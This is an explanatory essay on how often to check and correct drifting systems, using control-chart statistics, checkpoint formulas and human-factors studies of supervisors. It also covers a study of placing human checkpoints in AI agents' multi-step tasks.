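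The random walk in the earlier worked example had a standard deviation of 0.5 after one minute. If an operator corrects it every 25 minutes, the typical error over the interval is about 1.8. If the operator instead corrects it whenever the error reaches 2.5, they make no more corrections on average, but the typical error falls to 1.0 and the error never exceeds 2.5. If the operator only needs to stay within the tolerance of 5, the threshold can be 5, and the average time between corrections rises to 100 minutes.

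Correcting at an alarm works better than correcting on a schedule because the error grows differently in each run. On a schedule, the operator corrects at minute 25 whether the error is 0.1 or 4. If the error came only from a constant bias, it would reach the threshold after the same time in every run, so the alarm would go off at regular intervals and have no advantage over a schedule. Åström and Bernhardsson found that the advantage is greater for unstable systems than for a random walk, especially when corrections are far apart.

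### Where the advantage holds

Results for more complicated systems are harder to prove. Nishida and Okano (2026), in *Linear Quadratic Control With Event-Based Control Actions*, studied a controller that uses noisy measurements to choose both when to act and how strongly. It repeatedly plans a few steps ahead on the assumption that periodic control will follow. Its average cost, which includes the error, the effort of control and a penalty for each action, is no higher than that of periodic control at the same given period, because the periodic schedule is among the plans it can choose. Under additional conditions, they prove that the cost is strictly lower. The period in the comparison need not be the best one available.

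These results concern random disturbances and average performance. A trigger has no such general advantage against the worst possible disturbance, according to Antunes and Hespanha (2023) in *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ2 gain of h∞ optimal periodic control*. They measured performance by the largest effect a disturbance can have relative to its size. Under mild assumptions, no trigger can improve on the best periodic controller by this measure while also sending fewer readings, whatever the disturbance. They proved this by constructing a disturbance from full knowledge of the trigger and the controller. An ordinary gust of wind is unlikely to match that disturbance, so a trigger may still perform better and send fewer readings in practice, but a saboteur who knows the threshold is a more serious concern.

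The advantage can also disappear when many machines each have their own trigger. Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023), in *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, modelled a group of agents that move at random but are meant to stay together. Each agent monitors only its own position and, when it has moved far enough, triggers a correction that brings the whole group back together. In simulations, the trigger did better in small groups, but a schedule with the same average number of corrections did better above a group size somewhere between 30 and 55 agents. They prove that such a crossover exists and that changing the trigger's threshold doesn't move it. They suspect the cause is that each agent lacks information about the whole group. Their model assumes perfect communication, and they cite earlier work in which a trigger did worse than a schedule,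 even without a shared goal, once enough messages were lost.

### The costs of a trigger

A trigger reduces the number of interventions but requires more monitoring. Åström and Bernhardsson's calculation assumes that the error is monitored continuously. Separate readings work almost as well if they are much more frequent than the corrections. *Periodic Event-Triggered Prescribed Time Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025), a study of robot control, warns that a trigger can miss events if the time between readings is longer than the shortest time between events. Frequent readings take little effort with an electronic sensor, but if a person has to watch a screen all day to avoid three corrections, correcting on a schedule is probably less work.

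A trigger may also require corrections faster than anyone can make them. *Observer-Based Event-Triggered Control of Infinite-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2026) gives an extreme example, a system that can oscillate in infinitely many patterns, each faster than the last. A controller that acted every 0.2 time units failed to stabilise the tenth pattern and all faster ones. The trigger stabilised every pattern tested, but the wait for its first correction fell from 0.16 units for the slowest pattern to 0.0015 for the two-hundredth. Real equipment needs a minimum time between corrections, and *Sporadic event-based control of first-order linear stochastic systems* finds that triggers with such a minimum can still perform better than periodic control.

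Delay considerably reduces the advantage of a trigger over a schedule. Suppose a correction to the random walk takes ten minutes to arrive and then returns the error to zero. On a schedule, the operator checks at 15 minutes and the correction arrives at 25, when the error has about a 5 per cent chance of being outside the tolerance of 5. For the same chance with a trigger, the operator must lower the threshold from 5 to about 2.3 to leave room for the error to wander during the delay. The alarm then comes after about 22 minutes on average, and the correction after 32. Without the delay, the interval was 100 minutes with a trigger and 25 on a schedule.

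*Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in terms of information. The controller can infer from an alarm's timing that the error has reached the threshold, even if the message contains nothing else. Delay makes this information out of date. For an unstable system, this loss cancels the benefit of the timing information when the longest delay equals the inverse of the system's entropy rate, the rate at which it generates uncertainty. With entropy measured in bits, that delay is the time the error takes to double, about seven minutes in the earlier example.

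Measurement noise causes another difficulty. Suppose the instrument that measures the random walk has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and gives a reading every minute. Even when the true error is zero, about one reading in 80 will cross a threshold of 2.5. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but also lets real drift continue for longer. It is better to decide whether the system has moved from more than one reading.

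### Detecting slow drift in noisy readings

Factories have dealt with this problem since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, introduced the control chart. An operator plots each reading on a chart with limits drawn three standard deviations above and below the normal mean, and any reading outside the limits raises an alarm. The chart detects large, sudden changes well, but it treats each reading separately, so twenty readings slightly above the mean raise no alarm.

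A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up these small differences. First convert each reading $x_i$ to $z_i$, its distance from the normal mean in standard deviations. Then calculate

$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + z_i - k),$$

starting from $C_0 = 0$, and raise an alarm when $C_i$ exceeds a limit $H$. The allowance $k$ pulls the sum back towards zero when the readings are normal, and the sum can't fall below zero and build up credit. A second sum, with the sign of $z_i$ reversed, detects downward changes.

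The usual choices are $k = 0.5$ and $H = 5$. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, each reading adds half a unit on average, so the sum reaches 5 after about ten readings. Bourazas (2026) explains in his lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control*, that $k$ should be half the shift the operator wants to detect. With that choice, no other chart with the same average time to a false alarm detects the shift sooner on average.

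*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with simulated readings. The normal mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. After the seventh reading, the mean rises to about 56.5, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations. The upper sum develops as follows, with small differences in the last digit due to rounding:

| Reading | Value | $z_i$ | $C_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
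| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The fourth reading is the highest, but the next two bring the sum back down. After the change, no reading comes near the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65, but the sum rises with each reading and passes 5 at the twelfth, the fifth after the change.

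The chart also gives an estimate of the new mean, here 55.2. This is too low because it uses all eleven readings since the sum was last zero, and six of them came before the change. A correction of 5.2 would leave an error of about 1.3, so the operator should keep watching afterward. One way to detect a remaining error sooner is to restart the sum at 2.5 instead of zero. If the mean is still one standard deviation too high, this shortens the average time to an alarm from 10.4 readings to 6.35. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

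Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these values:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM ($k = 0.5$, $H = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

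The Shewhart figures are easy to verify. A normally distributed reading has a 0.27 per cent chance of falling more than three standard deviations from the mean, and $1/0.0027$ is about 370. After the mean shifts by one standard deviation, the nearer limit is two standard deviations away, so the chance of a reading outside the limits rises to 2.28 per cent, and $1/0.0228$ is about 44. The CUSUM figures require numerical calculation because each sum depends on the one before.

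The CUSUM detects a one-standard-deviation shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so many operators run both. Extra rules can make the Shewhart chart more sensitive, such as raising an alarm after a long run of readings on one side of the mean. According to the software company SigmaXL, applying all eight standard rules cuts the time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift to about 9.7 readings. But false alarms then occur every 88.5 readings on average, about five times as often as with the CUSUM.

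A CUSUM also suits gradual drift. If the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation with each reading and there is no noise, the sum stays at zero for the first five readings and passes 5 at the fifteenth. The system is then 1.5 standard deviations from its reference, and the operator has to decide whether detecting the drift at that point is soon enough.

Run lengths are measured in readings, so their duration depends on how often readings arrive. With a reading every minute, a CUSUM that gives a false alarm every 465 readings produces about three a day. With a reading every hour, false alarms come about 19 days apart, but finding a one-standard-deviation shift takes ten hours. Raising $H$ is often a better way to reduce false alarms than taking readings less often, because each extra unit delays the detection of that shift by about two readings but makes false alarms nearly three times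 as rare. These figures apply when the operator knows the normal mean and standard deviation and the noise is independent from one reading to the next. If high readings tend to follow high readings even when nothing is wrong, the sum builds up more easily and false alarms become more frequent.

### Choosing a method and backing it up

Correcting on a schedule is better when drift is steady and predictable, because an alarm adds little. It is also better when measuring the error requires a laboratory test or an expert's judgement, or when the response takes so long that an alarm would come too late. An alarm is worth using when departures are irregular, a cheap sensor measures the quantity that matters, and someone can respond quickly.

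There is also an intermediate method, self-triggering, in which each reading determines the time of the next. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026) writes it as

$$t_{k+1} = t_k + \tau(x(t_k)),$$

where $t_k$ is the time of one update, $x(t_k)$ the state at that time and $\tau$ the wait until the next. A doctor does this when she asks a patient with high blood pressure to come back in two weeks and a healthy one to come back in a year. Nobody has to monitor the patient in between, but the choice of date depends on a good forecast of how fast the condition can change.

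A trigger responds only to what its sensor measures. On a bottling line, an automatic scale can stop the machine when the bottles are too light, but it gives no warning if they contain the wrong drink. Likewise, an alarm on an AI agent's spending won't go off if the agent has misunderstood its instructions but is spending very little. The sensor may also drift, so the scale shows the right weight while the bottles get lighter.

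Antunes and Hespanha note that any trigger can have a maximum interval, after which it goes off whatever the reading. This limits how long the system can run without a correction. But if the correction relies on the same faulty scale, it will leave the error in place, so the backup check has to examine something else, for instance by weighing a few bottles on a second scale and tasting one.

These checks can come at fixed times or at random. A fixed time is a problem if the fault follows a timetable of its own. An inspector who visits at nine every morning may never see a fault that occurs only on the night shift, and staff who know when the inspector is coming can prepare. Completely random checks avoid both problems but sometimes leave very long gaps. A good compromise is to pick one random moment in each day. Suppose a fault starts at a random time and continues until the next check, which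 always finds it:

| Timing of checks, averaging one a day | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Same time every day | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| One random moment in each day | 14 hours | 48 hours |
| Completely random | 24 hours | no limit |

The compromise adds only two hours to the average wait. It still allows a gap of almost two days if one check comes early in the day and the next comes late the following day.

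### Signs of failure in the records

Records of checks and corrections often show that an arrangement isn't working, provided that they include the size and direction of each error and the checks that found nothing. The following patterns are worth looking for:

| Pattern in the records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Scheduled checks often find errors near or beyond the tolerance | The interval is too long |
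| Scheduled checks almost never find an error | The interval is shorter than necessary, or the check misses errors |
| Scheduled checks find nothing, but complaints cluster at one time of day | The fault occurs between checks |
| Most alarms lead to no fault | The threshold is too low for the noise |
| Alarms repeat at the shortest interval allowed | The system drifts faster than the corrections can remove the error, or the corrections don't work |
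| The alarm is quiet, but random checks find errors | The sensor has failed or measures the wrong thing |

A log with no alarms is the hardest to interpret. If the sensor works, it is good evidence that the system is close to its reference, but a disconnected sensor would produce the same log. Some estimation methods use the absence of an alarm as evidence. *A Unified Framework for Innovation-based Stochastic and Deterministic Event Triggers* (2025), for example, treats it as information that the latest measurement is near its predicted value.

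The usual frequency of alarms helps the operator judge whether a silent alarm means that there is no error to correct or that the sensor has failed. If a random walk triggers an alarm every 25 minutes on average, the chance of two hours without one is only about 0.3 per cent, so the operator should suspect the sensor. On a system that rarely goes wrong, a month without alarms may be normal and is little evidence either way. The operator can then introduce a small, known error to test whether the sensor is on and responds to it. Alternatively, the sensor can send a routine signal every few minutes, with an alarm if the signal is missing, but this shows only that the sensor is on.

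Repeated corrections in the same direction suggest a constant bias, even when every alarm is genuine and every correction works. In a pure random walk, upward and downward corrections are equally likely, and the chance that ten in a row go the same way is about one in 500. Removing the cause of the bias may make most of the corrections unnecessary.

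## Choosing the interval when human attention is costly

The tolerance for error determines the longest interval an operator can allow between checks, but checking more often may be better. Each check takes time that someone could spend on other work, while a longer wait between checks gives the error more time to do harm. The best interval minimizes the combined loss from checking and from error, and a formula gives that interval for simple kinds of drift.

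### The square-root rule

Take the random walk again. The variance of its error grows by $s^2$ a minute, and a check every $T$ minutes returns the error to zero, so the variance averages $s^2T/2$ over the interval. Let $c$ be the cost of a check, including any correction, and $q$ the cost per minute of an error of one unit. Suppose also that the harm grows with the square of the error, so that an error of two units costs $4q$ a minute. The total cost per minute is then

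$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{qs^2T}{2}.$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{c}{T^2} + \frac{qs^2}{2} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{qs^2}}.$$

In the earlier example, $s$ was 0.5. If a check costs 2 dollars and an error of one unit costs one cent a minute, the best interval is 40 minutes. Checks and errors then cost 5 cents a minute each, and these two costs are always equal at the best interval. However, the example's tolerance of 5 allowed at most 25 minutes between checks, so the operator has to check every 25 minutes. This raises the total cost only from 10 cents a minute to about 11.

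The penalty is small because the cost curve is flat near its lowest point. An interval twice as long as the best one, or half as long, raises the cost by 25 per cent. Overestimating the harm from errors by a factor of four halves the calculated interval, so it also raises the cost by only 25 per cent. Few organisations know $c$ or $q$ precisely, but a rough estimate of each is usually good enough.

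If the drift is instead a constant bias of $b$ units a minute, the squared error averages $b^2T^2/3$, and the best interval is the cube root of $3c/(2qb^2)$. With the bias of 0.1 from the earlier example and the same $c$ and $q$, that is 31 minutes.

The same method can be used to calculate how much an alarm is worth. If a sensor triggers each correction of the random walk, the average variance is a third of what it would be with scheduled corrections at the same average interval. The best average interval rises from 40 minutes to 69, and the total cost falls from 10 cents a minute to 5.8. The alarm is therefore worth having if it costs less than about 4 cents a minute to run.

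### Work lost to failures

Sometimes a system works correctly until it suddenly fails. In 1974 John Young derived a rule for this case, for long computer jobs that periodically save their progress. Let $M$ be the average time between failures and $c$ the time it takes to save. A crash destroys everything since the last save, which is half an interval on average, so the share of time lost is about

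$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}, \qquad\text{with the best interval}\qquad T^* = \sqrt{2cM}.$$

The formula is an approximation that works well when failures are much rarer than saves. If saving takes two minutes and the job fails once every 240 minutes, the best interval is about 31 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take 13 per cent of the time.

The same formula applies to a supervisor who takes two minutes to check a machine. A crashed computer stops and loses the work done before the crash, whereas an unsupervised machine that goes wrong keeps running and wastes the work it does until the next check. Either way, the loss averages half an interval, provided that the supervisor can tell when the fault began. If he can't, he has to discard the whole interval's work, so the best interval becomes $\sqrt{cM}$, about 22 minutes, and the loss rises to 18 per cent. A record that shows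 where the work went wrong therefore allows longer intervals as well as quicker repairs.

### The value of another look

These rules treat a check as a repair, but a check also gives the supervisor information, which goes out of date. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) sets out a procedure for deciding how long to wait between looks at a process, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls after each look using the best information available. It uses preposterior analysis, a Bayesian method of valuing information before collecting it. For each possible observation, the supervisor works out the best setting and the resulting gain, then averages the gains, weighted by probability.

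A sample is most valuable when it is new. As it ages, the process moves away from what the supervisor saw, until the sample predicts the current state no better than the long-run average does. Sampling again makes sense only when the expected gain outweighs the attention it requires.

The self-correcting system from the earlier example makes a convenient illustration. Without any checks, its error settles at a variance of 12.5, which at one cent per squared unit costs 12.5 cents a minute. A look that is $t$ minutes old, together with the adjustment that followed it, still saves

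$$g(t) = 12.5\,e^{-t/50}$$

cents a minute. Over its whole life a look saves 6.25 dollars, so if a look costs more than that, the supervisor should never look at all. At 2 dollars a look, the best interval is 58 minutes, compared with 40 for a random walk that receives the same pushes. At 5 dollars it is 150 minutes, compared with 63.

After 19 minutes, a new look would already save enough, while its information stays useful, to justify the attention it takes. Waiting until 58 minutes is still better, because the old information keeps some of its value until then and the supervisor looks less often.

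Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people with the best strategy in a task of this type. Participants predicted a randomly varying signal and were penalized for each sample and for the squared error of their predictions. One consistent fault was their reluctance to choose long intervals, even when the best strategy used them. So people who set their own checking intervals may check more often than is optimal.

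Calculating the interval also takes effort. In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, a review of the psychology of supervision, Moray (1980) points out that working out the interval and judging when it is over become a second task for the supervisor. A timer can signal when the interval is over, but the supervisor must still work out how long it should be.

### How people divide their looks

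John Senders, who measured how long drivers could go without seeing the road, also studied how people watch several instruments at once. He started from the sampling theorem in communication theory. If a signal's bandwidth, the highest frequency it contains, is $W$ cycles a second, then $2W$ evenly spaced samples a second are enough to reconstruct it completely. A dial with a bandwidth of half a cycle a second needs one look a second, and a dial that moves ten times more slowly needs one every ten seconds.

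Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, tested this with six dials. The needles moved irregularly, each with its own bandwidth, and observers pressed a silent switch whenever a needle passed 40 in either direction on a scale that ended at 50. A look at an instrument takes about 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement, so a person can manage about 2.5 looks a second. The six dials required 2.4, nearly as many as a person can manage. The observers practised for an hour a day for ten days before the researchers filmed their eyes.

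Equipment faults spoiled the recordings of two of the five observers. The averages for the other three, with a correction for successive looks at the same dial that the film could not separate, were:

| Bandwidth of the dial (cycles per second) | Looks per second, sampling theorem | Looks per second, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
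| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The observers looked more often at faster dials, but the differences were much smaller than the theorem requires. They looked at the fastest dial less than four times as often as the slowest, when the theorem requires sixteen times as often. On a graph of looks against bandwidth, the best-fitting straight line had a slope of 1.34 instead of 2. Senders's first study of this kind, in 1954, had found a slope of 2.4 with four dials, so it is not settled whether looks increase with bandwidth more slowly or more quickly than the theorem requires.

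Senders and colleagues suggested that forgetting explains some of the extra looks at slow dials. The theorem allows almost 17 seconds between looks at the slowest dial, but the observers looked at it every four and a half seconds. After 17 seconds and many readings of the other five dials, an observer may no longer remember what it showed. The fast signals may also have been easier to predict than truly random movements, because the signals were sums of regular waves.

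One equipment fault stopped the fastest dial just before one observer's recording. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second and 9 in the third, and by the tenth she had stopped looking at it. She divided the time this freed almost equally among the other five dials.

In another of the group's experiments, two of the six signals had a correlation of 0.9, so reading one dial gave a good estimate of the other. The observers spent only about 7 per cent less time on the pair than independent signals would have required, and four of the five seemed unaware that the two were related. People who supervise several similar machines may need someone to tell them that they can learn a good deal about one machine from another's readings.

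The sampling theorem also answers a harder question than most supervisors face. It concerns reconstructing the whole signal, when a supervisor usually needs to know only whether the signal is about to cross a limit. For that purpose the supervisor can use self-triggering and let the last reading set the time of the next look. Suppose the supervisor reads an error of $Y$ and leaves it alone. If $\rho(T)$ is the correlation between the error now and the error $T$ minutes later, and $\sigma$ is the long-run standard deviation, the supervisor should look again when

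$$\rho(T)\,Y + z\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho(T)^2} = L.$$

The first term is the error to expect after $T$ minutes, and the second is a margin of $z$ standard deviations for unpredictable changes. For the self-correcting system with a tolerance of 5 and $z = 2$, a reading of zero allows 35 minutes before the next check. A reading of 2.5 allows only 8 minutes, and a reading of 4 allows 1 minute. The interval shrinks quickly because an error already halfway to the limit needs a much smaller disturbance to cross it. A supervisor who leaves such an error uncorrected therefore needs to check again soon.

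Whether people keep to any such rule depends on practice and workload. Moray reports that beginners in tasks like these may check the dials in clockwise order, and that their looks come to match the signals only after hours of practice, when they are no longer aware of where they are looking. A colleague suggested to him that observers follow the theorem only when they work near their limit. With time to spare, they adopt conscious strategies that fit it less well. When a system needs a check only every few hours, nobody gets enough repetitions to develop an unconscious sense of timing, so a calculated schedule is safer than intuition.

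### One supervisor, several systems

An observer can read only one dial at a time, and a second dial that needs attention has to wait. The same is true of someone who supervises several robots or AI agents. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study how people work with robots, described this case with two quantities. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The number of robots that one person can supervise, the fan-out, is at most

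$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}.$$

If each robot can work alone for 25 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can handle six robots, a number called the fan-out. Interaction time also has to include the time the person spends remembering what each robot was doing. If that adds two and a half minutes to each visit, the fan-out falls to four.

The formula assumes that the robots need attention in turn, at regular intervals. When they need it at irregular times, they queue. Suppose the time until a robot needs help and the length of each visit are exponentially distributed, with averages of 25 and five minutes. With six robots, each one waits about seven minutes for help on average, even though the supervisor is idle almost a fifth of the time. With four robots, the average wait is about three minutes. If waiting does damage, the supervisor has to take on fewer robots than the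 fan-out formula gives and accept some idle time.

Faster machines can reduce the fan-out. If an AI agent writes code for 20 minutes and a programmer then needs 10 minutes to review it, the fan-out is three. If a new version writes the same amount of code in 10 minutes, the fan-out falls to two. The programmer still completes six reviews an hour, so the faster agent doesn't increase total output unless reviews become quicker or the work needs fewer of them.

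### Where to check an agent's work

Most AI agents of 2025 completed a whole task before the user checked the result. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for a better arrangement. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for five tasks each, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking video game Overcooked. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Participants didn't find checking every step any more appealing, and one preferred to "do it myself".

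In most of the 40 trials, people followed the same sequence. They first checked whether the final result was right. If it wasn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent by explaining the mistake, and the agent redid the work from that step onward. People checked the result in all 40 trials, diagnosed a problem in 35 and corrected the agent in 33.

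Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a model that places checkpoints, planned points at which the agent waits for a person to confirm the work so far. Step $k$ succeeds with probability $p_k$, and once one step is wrong, the result stays wrong until the user intervenes. Suppose the user knows that the first $i$ steps are right and will next check after step $j$. The chance that everything is still right at that check is

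$$P_{ij} = p_{i+1}\,p_{i+2}\cdots p_j,$$

and the chance that step $m$ is the first wrong one is

$$F_{im} = p_{i+1}\cdots p_{m-1}\,(1-p_m).$$

Let $V_i$ be the shortest expected time to finish from step $i$. If every step takes the same time to diagnose and redo, the expected time with the next check after step $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = t_{conf} + P_{ij}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_{im}\Big[(m-i)\,t_{diag} + t_{corr} + (j-m+1)\,t_{redo} + V_{m-1}\Big].$$

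Every confirmation takes some of the user's time. If the work is right, only the time from step $j$ onward remains. If step $m$ is wrong, the user inspects every step up to $m$ and explains the correction, and the agent repeats steps $m$ to $j$. The user then knows only that the steps before $m$ are right, so the remaining expected time is calculated from step $m-1$.

The best next check is the $j$ with the smallest $T_{ij}$, and that smallest value is $V_i$. A check always follows the last step, and no work remains after it, so the calculation starts there and works backwards. It can omit $t_{corr}$ because every error needs an explanation whatever the schedule.

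The paper gives an example with five steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. If the first four steps are known to be right, the only possible check is after step 5:

$$V_4 = 1 + 0.15\,(1 + 1 + V_4), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_4 = 1.53.$$

Repeating the calculation for earlier starting points gives the full schedule:

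| Steps known to be right | Best next check | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 1 and 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 to 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 1 to 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

The user should check after step 2, because the first two steps are the least reliable, and then let the agent finish. If the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, the agent redoes step 2 and the next check comes after step 3. This plan takes 7.51 units on average. Checking after every step takes 8.96, and checking only at the end takes 9.68.

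When all steps are equally reliable and errors are fairly rare, the schedule comes close to Young's rule, with steps in place of minutes. An error is on average halfway between two checks, so the user diagnoses about half of the steps and the agent redoes about half. The best number of steps between checks is then roughly

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\,t_{conf}}{(1-p)(t_{diag}+t_{redo})}}.$$

In one of the paper's simulations, the agent edits an image in 16 steps. Confirming takes 10 seconds, diagnosing 3 and redoing 10. The formula gives a check about every four steps if each step has a 91 per cent success rate, and about every twelve if the rate is 99 per cent. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the full model placed checks after nearly every step at success rates of 70 per cent or less, and only one check, at the end, at 99 per cent.

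They also compared the model's schedules with random ones in 5,000 simulated runs each. The model's schedules did slightly better than the best random schedule, which used the same number of checks on average. The number of checks therefore seems to matter more than their exact positions, at least when the steps are alike. When some steps are much riskier than others, the model moves the checks towards them.

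A new agent's success rate is uncertain, but users can update their estimate as it works. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting successes and failures, starting from counts that represent earlier evidence such as benchmark scores. Suppose the earlier evidence is worth nine successes and one failure, for an estimate of 90 per cent. After 20 correct steps, the estimate rises to 29 out of 30, or about 97 per cent. With the image-editing times, the interval grows from about four steps to seven. A failure on the next step would shorten it to about five.

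### The experiment

To test the model, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played Overcooked, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and put an error at the same stage of both versions.

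With the model's checkpoints, the tasks took 229 seconds on average, 13.5 per cent less than the 265 seconds with a check only at the end. The saving was 17 per cent for shopping, 16 per cent for Overcooked and 7 per cent for image editing. People spent more time on confirmations in total, but they saved more than that on diagnosis and repeated work. Each confirmation took 38 per cent less time because they had fewer steps to think about. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

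The checkpoints cut the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early in the task and by about 2 per cent when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5 per cent, because the earlier checks had taken time and found nothing.

Every task in this comparison contained an error. Participants also did one task without an error, so that they would not always expect one, but they did it with only one of the two methods. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would be free of errors, and the extra checks could only add time to those runs. The average time saving with such an agent is therefore probably less than 13.5 per cent, unless runs with several errors make up the difference. It would be smaller still with a more reliable agent. People may still prefer checkpoints when they no longer save time, since 63 per cent of participants also agreed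 that intermediate checks reduced their mental burden.

Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as shopping, although agents often failed at them. A schedule based on actual error rates would have included more checks on these tasks than participants wanted.

### When the assumptions fail

The model requires results to be clearly right or wrong, which is true of a shopping list but not of a hotel choice. In the first study, an agent sometimes picked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport, and participants could not easily say whether this was an error. In such cases, more frequent checks produce more doubts, and a clearer initial instruction would help more.

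It also assumes that users recognise errors when they see them. In five of the 40 trials in the first study they failed to identify one, and errors in long agent records are often harder to find. The effect on the interval is easiest to calculate with Young's rule. If each check finds an existing fault with probability $h$, the fault survives $1/h - 1$ extra checks on average, and the best interval becomes

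$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{cM}{1/h - 1/2}}.$$

With $h = 1$, the interval is the original 31 minutes. If checks find only half of the faults, the interval falls to 18 minutes and the share of time lost rises from 13 to 22 per cent.

This correction works only if a second look has a fresh chance of finding the fault. Someone who doesn't know that a figure is wrong will approve it every time. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a mistaken approval also misdirects later diagnosis, because the user treats all the steps before it as correct and starts looking for the problem at a point past the real error. $h$ is also likely to change as checks become more frequent, because people's attention fades when repeated checks find nothing.

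The assumption that one wrong step spoils everything after it can also be too pessimistic. An agent that reliably corrected its own errors would resemble the self-correcting system and need fewer checks. Relying on this without evidence is risky, however. In three of the Overcooked trials, participants never found the original error because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

Finally, the model counts the harm from an error only as the time it takes to find and redo the work. This makes no sense for an email to the wrong person or a permanently deleted file, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. If the action is wrong with probability $1-p$, the harm costs $H$ and a check beforehand catches the mistake with probability $h$, checking is worthwhile when

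$$(1-p)\,h\,H > c.$$

For example, suppose an agent picks the wrong recipient once in a hundred emails, and each mistake does $500 of harm. A check that catches four out of five such mistakes saves $4 per email on average, so it is worth making if it costs $2. If the harm were only $50, the same check would save 40 cents, less than it costs, and the user should let the agent send the email without it.

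## What occasional supervision does to the person supervising

Two quantities in the formulas for the checking interval describe the supervisor: $h$, the chance that a check finds an existing fault, and $d$, the delay before a correction takes effect. Both depend on what the supervisor has been doing for the past few hours and months, although the calculations treated them as fixed. A long run without faults tends to lower $h$ and lengthen $d$.

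A reliable system produces such runs even if the supervisor checks it at the best interval. Under Young's rule, the share of checks that find a fault is roughly the interval divided by the average time between failures:

$$\frac{T^*}{M} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{M}}.$$

In the earlier example, a check took two minutes and the machine failed once every 240 minutes, so about one check in eight found a fault. If engineers make the machine 60 times more reliable, it fails once every 240 hours. The best interval between checks rises from 31 minutes to four hours, and only one check in 60 finds a fault. A supervisor who works eight-hour shifts, five days a week, then finds a fault about once every six weeks. The four-hour interval is best only if the supervisor still finds and corrects faults as well as before.

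### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the small blips made by German submarines. Although well trained and highly motivated, they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, describes his 1948 findings. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped twice as far, and the watcher had to report each double jump. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

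Psychologists call the decline in a watcher's performance over time the vigilance decrement. In experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. The decline is worse when ordinary events come quickly, because the watcher has to inspect each one. People are also less accurate when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest between them.

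A supervisor who looks at a machine for two minutes every half hour doesn't watch long enough for their vigilance to decline much, and a known schedule lets them rest between checks. In this respect, intermittent monitoring is easier on people than continuous monitoring. But even in a short check, people detect rare signals less accurately and more slowly than common ones.

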